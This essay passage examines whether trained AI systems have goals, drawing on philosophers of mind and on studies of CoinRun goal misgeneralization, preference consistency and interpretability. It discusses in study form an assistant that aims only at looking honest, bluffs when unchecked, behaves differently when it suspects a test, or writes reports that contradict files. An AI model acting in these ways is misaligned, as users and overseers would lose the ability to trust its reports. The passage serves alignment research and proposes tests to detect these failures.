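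A system could satisfy the historical claim by judging that honesty is worth caring about and coming to care about it for that reason. To look for something like this, researchers could train one copy of a model on good reasons for refusing to blackmail people and another on equally fluent bad ones, such as that the target's name has an even number of letters. If both copies behaved equally well in new situations, the quality of the reasons would have made no difference. If only the good reasons helped, that would suggest that training had used the model's understanding of what counts as a good reason. Even then, the algorithm might have changed the model's goals through that understanding without the model ever drawing the conclusion for itself.

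## Whether a goal's origin matters to attributing it

Training might make the honest assistant care about honesty for its own sake, even though it never concluded that it should. Someone who accepts the attributive claim, that we may attribute only reachable goals to a system, will object to this description. Whether they are right depends on what it takes to have a goal. On some theories, a system's past is irrelevant to what it wants. On others, its past helps determine what it wants, but the relevant history need not involve reasoning.

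### Goals as explanations of behaviour

Jebari and Lundborg took their standard for attributing desires from Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that a good explanation should be accurate, should make predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and should make those predictions easy to work out.

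If we know that a woman wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking a lot of it, and that she may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle give more accurate predictions, but nobody could do the calculations. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict anything, because we can't tell when the apple wants this except by seeing it fall.

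People can be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone who chatted for an hour with ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced stock responses, might be sure that it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald point out that treating ELIZA as a lookup table explains its behavior better, because this also predicts its mistakes. But a system can have beliefs and desires that don't explain everything it does, just as people's desires don't explain why they shiver.

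None of the three criteria mentions where a goal came from. Suppose again that training made the assistant want prime word counts. If we ask it to shorten a 23-word reply, we can predict it will cut at least four words, since 22, 21 and 20 are not prime. If we persuade it that a hyphenated word counts as two, it should recount and edit again. If predictions like these kept succeeding, we would be justified in attributing the desire, even if we knew the assistant could not have reached it by reasoning.

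The attributive claim is therefore false on Dennett's standard. Jebari and Lundborg don't need it, because their claim that new desires come only from old ones is about what an agent can do by itself. On the standard they adopt, we can first establish that a system has a desire and then ask how the system acquired it.

### Making allowances for an agent's history

The same behaviour often fits several combinations of belief and desire. A man who puts up his umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or he may want to get wet and believe that they let it through.

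In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires must make sense of his behaviour. Under another, the principle of charity, we interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, which is roughly what we would believe and desire in his place. We have to allow for Karl's history of evidence and training, which may have led him into understandable errors. If all his teachers had told him that umbrellas let the rain through, it would be less far-fetched to interpret him as believing it.

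In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that charity also counts against attributing very odd desires. For example, we should assume that someone has a basic desire to live a long time, rather than a desire to live a long time unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

The desire for a prime number of words is similarly odd. A charitable interpreter would first look for something more sensible, such as a desire to please users and a false belief that they like prime numbers. Writing a prime number of words would then be a means to pleasing users, and the assistant could have reached that goal by reasoning. Charity is therefore some reason to prefer reachable goals when we interpret a system.

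But other evidence can outweigh this preference. If we tell the assistant that users never count its words and its word counts are still prime, we have to suppose either that it doesn't believe us or that it wants primes for their own sake. If it acts on everything else we tell it about users, it is hard to argue that it doesn't believe us here. Its training history may also support attributing the odd desire to it. The desire is much less surprising once we learn that training rewarded prime word counts regardless of what users thought.

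Lewis was writing about people. His principle of charity has to be extended to count a reward's effects on a model's parameters as part of the history an interpreter considers. The extension seems reasonable, because an interpreter who asks what a history is likely to have produced has no reason to ignore the parts that bypassed the agent's understanding.

### What selection favoured a state for

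Teleosemantic theories give the past a larger role. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on these theories, the content of a mental state depends on its function, which depends on why natural selection favoured the state. For example, toads have a perceptual state that occurs when something small, dark and moving is in front of them. Toads with this state caught more flies, which helps to explain what the state represents. We can extend the idea to goals by saying that a desire aims at whatever effect led selection to favour it.

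Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection for such theories to apply to language models. Training tends to keep arrangements of weights that reduce error, much as evolution tends to keep traits that help animals survive. Mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm adjusts each weight in a direction that should help. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, since both processes give us a sense in which a system can succeed or fail.

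Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained only by supervised learning are not. Supervised learning improves each output as a response to one input. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect what it encounters next, and training favours outputs that lead to good results over a whole series of interactions. On this view, a language model trained only to predict text would have no goals, but reinforcement learning on long tasks might give it some.

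Teleosemantic theories, like the attributive claim, hold that a goal's origin matters, but they require a history of selection rather than a history of reasoning. On these theories, the assistant's concern for honesty is a clear example of a goal if training favoured it because of its effects.

The theories differ on Donald Davidson's example of Swampman. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Similarly, someone could in principle fill a language model's network with random parameters that, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, exactly match those of the trained assistant.

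On Dennett's standard, the accidental assistant wants whatever the trained one wants, because they will behave in the same way. It wants nothing on a simple teleosemantic theory, because no selection process has acted on it. Lewis's principles are less decisive. The accidental assistant has no history that could excuse its errors, but the trained assistant's beliefs and desires still make better sense of the accidental assistant's behaviour than any others we could give it.

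Davidson denied that Swampman had thoughts. Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, for instance, because he had never met them. Yet Lederman and Mahowald cite Davidson alongside Dennett as an interpretationist. Someone can evidently believe both that attitudes depend on how we would interpret an agent and that the interpreter has to know the agent's past.

None of these theories supports the attributive claim. The claim would also exclude too much, because nobody reasons her way to her first desires. If only reachable goals counted, we could not say that a newborn wants milk. A defender could make an exception for first desires, but she would have to explain why it doesn't also cover a trained network's first goals. She would also have to explain why we shouldn't count later goals that arrive in much the same way, such as the sexual desires people acquire at puberty.

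### A coin in the wrong place

The theories have different implications for a real agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained it to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. The agent trained on many computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It made this mistake much less often when the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

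During training, the hypothesis that the agent wanted the coin predicted the same moves as the hypothesis that it wanted to reach the end of the level. Dennett's standard gave no reason to choose between them until the coin was moved, when the second hypothesis began to predict much better. The agent's parameters had not changed, so it is natural to say that the agent had never wanted the coin.

One could reply that the agent wanted the coin and believed it was at the end. Lewis's principle gives this some support, because an agent that has found the coin at the end of every previous level is making an understandable mistake. Similarly, a man who has just moved house may reach for a light switch where the old one was, without wanting to touch a bare wall. However, the coin is visible on the screen. The more often the agent passes right next to it, the harder it is to maintain that the agent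 wants it, unless the network can't tell coins from the background. Researchers could investigate whether it can by looking for internal activity that tracks the coin's position.

Teleosemantic theories disagree about the CoinRun agent's goal, as they do about what a toad's perceptual state represents. On Karen Neander's account, the toad's state represents the small, dark, moving objects it reliably responds to. Other philosophers say it represents food, because only food benefited the toad's ancestors. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the right survived training because it led to coins. If the agent's goal is the effect that earned the reward, it is still aiming at coins and now fails to get them, but if its goal is the feature it learned to respond to, it is aiming at the end of the level.

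| Theory | Goal before the coin moves | Goal after the coin moves |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | The coin or the end of the level | The end of the level |
| Lewis | The coin, with a true belief about where it is | The coin, with a false belief, unless the agent clearly detects the coin and ignores it |
| Teleosemantics, based on what earned the reward | The coin | The coin |
| Teleosemantics, based on what the agent responds to | The end of the level | The end of the level |

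Someone who needs to predict the agent's behaviour should describe it as trying to reach the end. Describing it as aiming at coins explains what its training was for, and so why we count its behaviour as a failure, but would mislead anyone who relied on it to collect coins.

All four rows leave out the possibility that the agent has no goal and simply tends to move right. One could test this by building levels in which the only route to the end doubles back to the left. An agent with the goal of reaching the end should eventually take the detour if it can plan one, whereas an agent with only the habit of moving right would keep running into the wall.

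Another experiment by the same researchers shows how an instrumental goal might turn into a final one. An agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were more chests than keys in training, so it was always worth picking up another key. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. An agent that reasoned from its desire to open chests would have ignored the extra keys. Training had given this agent either a separate desire for keys or a habit of picking them up.

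Training for honesty could go wrong in the same way. Raters reward replies that look honest, and in training most of these replies probably are honest. The assistant might come to aim at honesty or at looking honest, and developers could not tell which from its record of rewards. They would have to test it on cases where the two differ, such as questions where the true answer sounds evasive and a false one sounds frank.

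### Whether language models want anything

A language model can talk about goals without having any, which makes it harder to interpret than a game-playing agent. Some writers compare these models to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written but don't believe or want anything. Lederman and Mahowald partly defend the comparison. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare has meaning because of its causal connection to a sentence that a person wrote. They argue that even a completely new sentence from a language model can inherit its meaning from the training data.

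They think names invented by a model are a problem for the comparison. They asked ChatGPT to pick a historical person, make up a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, took part in the Reign of Terror and was executed. This is plausibly Robespierre, but if the model made the name up, nobody had used it for him before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training data. According to a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing, and there would be no puzzle if the model had such an intention.

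Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising reply is that readers supply the reference. In response, they imagine a frog that croaks only on nights before rain and whose croak sounds like the word "rain". People could learn about the weather from this frog, but its croak would not be a word. They admit that a better theory of how readers supply meaning might avoid this problem. They treat invented names as only some evidence that models have intentions.

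They also argue that attributing attitudes makes models easier to predict. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it may say that she does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict this answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor, but we could never work it out from the model's weights. The prediction depends almost entirely on that belief. It also assumes that the model wants to answer the question, but almost any conversation would support attributing that desire. The example is therefore better evidence for beliefs than for any particular final goal.

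Goldstein and Levinstein draw a similar distinction between representing the world and being disposed to act in it. They are confident that language models represent the world, and one of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a view of the board. A separate program could read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited this activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model's predicted moves changed to match, so it must have been using the information.

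Othello-GPT learned to produce legal moves using a representation of the board, but this does not show that it wants to win, because one can list the legal moves in a position without caring who wins. To attribute desires, Goldstein and Levinstein look for behaviour stable enough that the pursuit of a goal explains it best, and they find some in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to propose more generous offers after it had played the responder.

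Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, provide stronger evidence. They may break a long task into parts, test the result and change their approach when something fails. If an agent wanted the program to work, we would expect it to try another method when the first one failed.

Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. Users set these agents' goals in a prompt, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies that don't form a coherent set of desires. The first reason fits badly with interpretationism, because if only behaviour matters, a goal's source should be irrelevant. A builder can want to finish a kitchen because a customer asked for it. The real difficulty is that we learn little about an agent's own final goals by watching it follow instructions.

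They think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in wording can greatly change what a language model does, which makes it hard to explain its outputs by a single goal. One possible reply they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs, and that the model may sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

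If each conversation creates a separate agent, we can't say that training installed a goal in the model unless nearly all of these agents have it. The hypothesis that the model always wants to please the user avoids this problem but may explain too much, because whatever the model says, we can suppose that it expected the user to like it. The hypothesis becomes useful only if we can predict what would please a particular user, and then find that the model gives up other things to provide it.

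### Objections from how models work

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that much scepticism about language models relies on bad arguments. One is that a model is just a text predictor because it predicts text. By the same reasoning, a van Gogh painting is just pigment in oil. Another is that a model has no mind because it makes mistakes. They point out that children make things up and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody concludes that they have no thoughts or desires.

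Cappelen and Dever also describe a form of argument they call a game of lacks. A critic says that a mental capacity requires some condition, and then that language models don't meet it. For instance, the critic might say that having desires requires a capacity for pleasure. When the argument is about language, Cappelen and Dever reply that they are more certain that ChatGPT can tell them that Paris is the capital of France than they are of any theory about how words connect to the world. So if a theory implies that ChatGPT can't talk about Paris, they doubt the theory.

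Reversing the argument is less convincing for goals, because a user can see at once that a model has answered her question, but whether it wants to help her depends partly on what it would do in situations she hasn't seen. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent only on its training levels, for example, could easily have thought that it wanted coins. The objection based on the capacity for pleasure is weak, since on the action-based theory a desire need not involve any feeling. Cappelen and Dever are also right that occasional mistakes don't show that a model lacks attitudes. But Lederman and Mahowald say that if a model contradicted itself radically on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

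Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions their words would need to mean anything. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on her intentions. To mean the animal, she needn't consciously think about what she intends. It is enough if a thought about the animal explains why she says it.

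Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing in a language model can play this role. Before a model processes text, another program breaks the text into fragments and gives each a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. They add that developers train models to predict fragments of text from start to finish. They conclude that if a model has any implicit intentions, it intends to predict the missing fragment.

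The argument about numbers applies only to the first stage of processing. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates its representation of a word using the words that came before it. The network can therefore represent "bat" differently after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket.

The argument from training depends on a goal's origin. Like a teleosemantic argument, it treats what training selects for as what the system intends, but these can differ. Evolution favoured hunger because animals that ate enough had more offspring, but people don't usually eat lunch in order to have children. Goldstein and Levinstein make the related point that a model may need to represent the world to predict text about it, in which case training it to predict text would also select for representing the world.

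Not all training aims at predicting existing text. If Butlin is right, a model could acquire goals during reinforcement learning even if pre-training gave it none. A lack of communicative intentions also would not show that a model has no goals at all, since a dog can want its dinner without using words to mean anything.

### Measuring preferences and effort

Some researchers have tried to infer language models' preferences from their choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from hundreds, and tested whether a utility function could account for the choices. They looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, because no utility function allows these. If each of the three choices were random, a cycle would occur 25% of the time. The researchers found that cycles became rarer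 as models became more capable, and that the largest models produced them less than 1% of the time.

The largest models were clearly not choosing at random. But a model that had learned which outcomes people generally describe as better could give consistent answers without caring about the outcomes, just as a novelist can choose consistently on behalf of a character. Forcing a model to choose between two options may also make it appear to have a preference when it has none. The outcomes were also hypothetical, so choosing one did nothing to bring it about. A stable ranking is evidence of desire only if it also guides what the model does, preferably when acting on it requires giving something up.

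Tom Everitt and colleagues studied action more directly in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). A model can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. To separate these causes, the researchers measured a model's skill at what a task required, estimated from this how well the model could do, and compared the estimate with how well it did. The tasks involved building towers from blocks, which required gathering information, planning, and carrying out the plan.

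Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could build a tower of 100 centimetres if it used its skills fully, and that choosing blocks at random would give 60. If it builds a tower of 90, it has achieved 30 of the possible 40 centimetres of improvement, or 75%. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did not use their abilities fully and that encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

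Their measure shows how well a model pursues a goal that someone has given it, not what it would pursue if left to itself. The assistant with the utility function u, which cares only about completing tasks, and the assistant with u′ could both score highly at building towers. The results still count against the idea that every failure reflects a lack of ability. They also suggest that we shouldn't conclude a model lacks a goal just because it doesn't do everything it could to achieve it.

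### Looking for goals inside a model

Interpretationists don't think a desire requires any particular kind of internal state, so for them a model's internal activity matters only as a guide to what it will do. It matters much more to representationalists, who think a desire is an internal state with the right content and effects. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will have the easier task with language models, because researchers can observe and change everything that happens inside a model.

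In one of the clearest results, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model represented possible rhyming words before it wrote the line that led up to them. In one case it planned to end a line with "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed the representation of that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The planned word seems to have worked like a small goal, because the model adjusted the earlier words to fit the new ending. But this goal lasted for only a line and served the task of writing a rhyme, so it was at most instrumental.

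More general methods are harder to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe activation oracles, language models that other researchers trained to read a model's internal activity and answer questions about it in ordinary language. These oracles have uncovered misalignment that developers deliberately introduced through fine-tuning. An oracle's answer is still only another model's interpretation, and the oracle might attribute a goal because people usually describe similar behaviour that way. To check the answer, researchers could alter the activity that led to it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected if the model had that goal.

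Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check by strengthening and weakening the "toxic persona" feature. Their results show that the feature helps cause misaligned answers, but not that it represents something the model is trying to achieve, since strengthening a feature that controlled only tone would also change the answers.

Later research on Othello-GPT is another reason for caution. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, some researchers think the model uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general principles, to choose its moves from the board. A model that appears to value honesty might similarly have separate rules for missing figures, uncertain dates and unread files, but no general representation of honesty. Dennett's standard could still justify attributing the goal if the rules covered enough cases, though a representationalist would be more reluctant.

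### Telling a goal from a pattern of behaviour

One way to tell whether something is a goal or just a pattern is to see how it combines with other goals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that knows two routes to a large piece of cheese. One is the best route by way of a small blue piece on one side, and the other is the best route by way of a small pink piece on the other side. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the large piece and miss both small ones. A rat that wanted all three pieces would work out a new route.

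We could test the assistant in a similar way. Suppose training has separately taught it to admit when figures are missing and to keep its replies short. We ask it for a table in which five figures are missing, and leave no room for a sentence of explanation. If the assistant has only blended two habits, it might leave out the admission or cut it off halfway, whereas if it has both goals, it might put a dash in each empty cell, even if it never did this in training.

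If the assistant wants users to know what is missing, its beliefs should also affect what it does. It should stop mentioning a gap once it learns that the user already knows about it, whereas an assistant with only a habit of mentioning gaps would probably carry on. It should also look for another way to tell the user when the usual one is blocked, such as writing a note in the file if it can't send a message. Success in several unfamiliar cases like these would be good evidence of a goal. Thousands of honest replies to questions like those in its training would be weaker evidence, since a habit could produce them equally well.

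We can't tell from these tests whether the goal is final. An assistant that wanted only to complete tasks might pass all of them if it thought users would reject a misleading report. We would also need cases where it is convinced that nobody will check and that bluffing would complete more tasks. If it still admitted the gap, and other evidence made a mere habit unlikely, a final goal of honesty would be the best explanation. But we would have to make sure it didn't suspect a test, because an assistant that expected researchers to read its replies would have an instrumental reason to be honest.

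None of this requires showing that the assistant could have reasoned its way to honesty. Its history still helps us decide what to test, because training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same rewards. Anyone who knew that the coin was always at the end of the level in training would have known to move it for the test. Similarly, if developers know that raters never saw the files behind the assistant's reports, they should test whether it writes reports that look honest but contradict the files.
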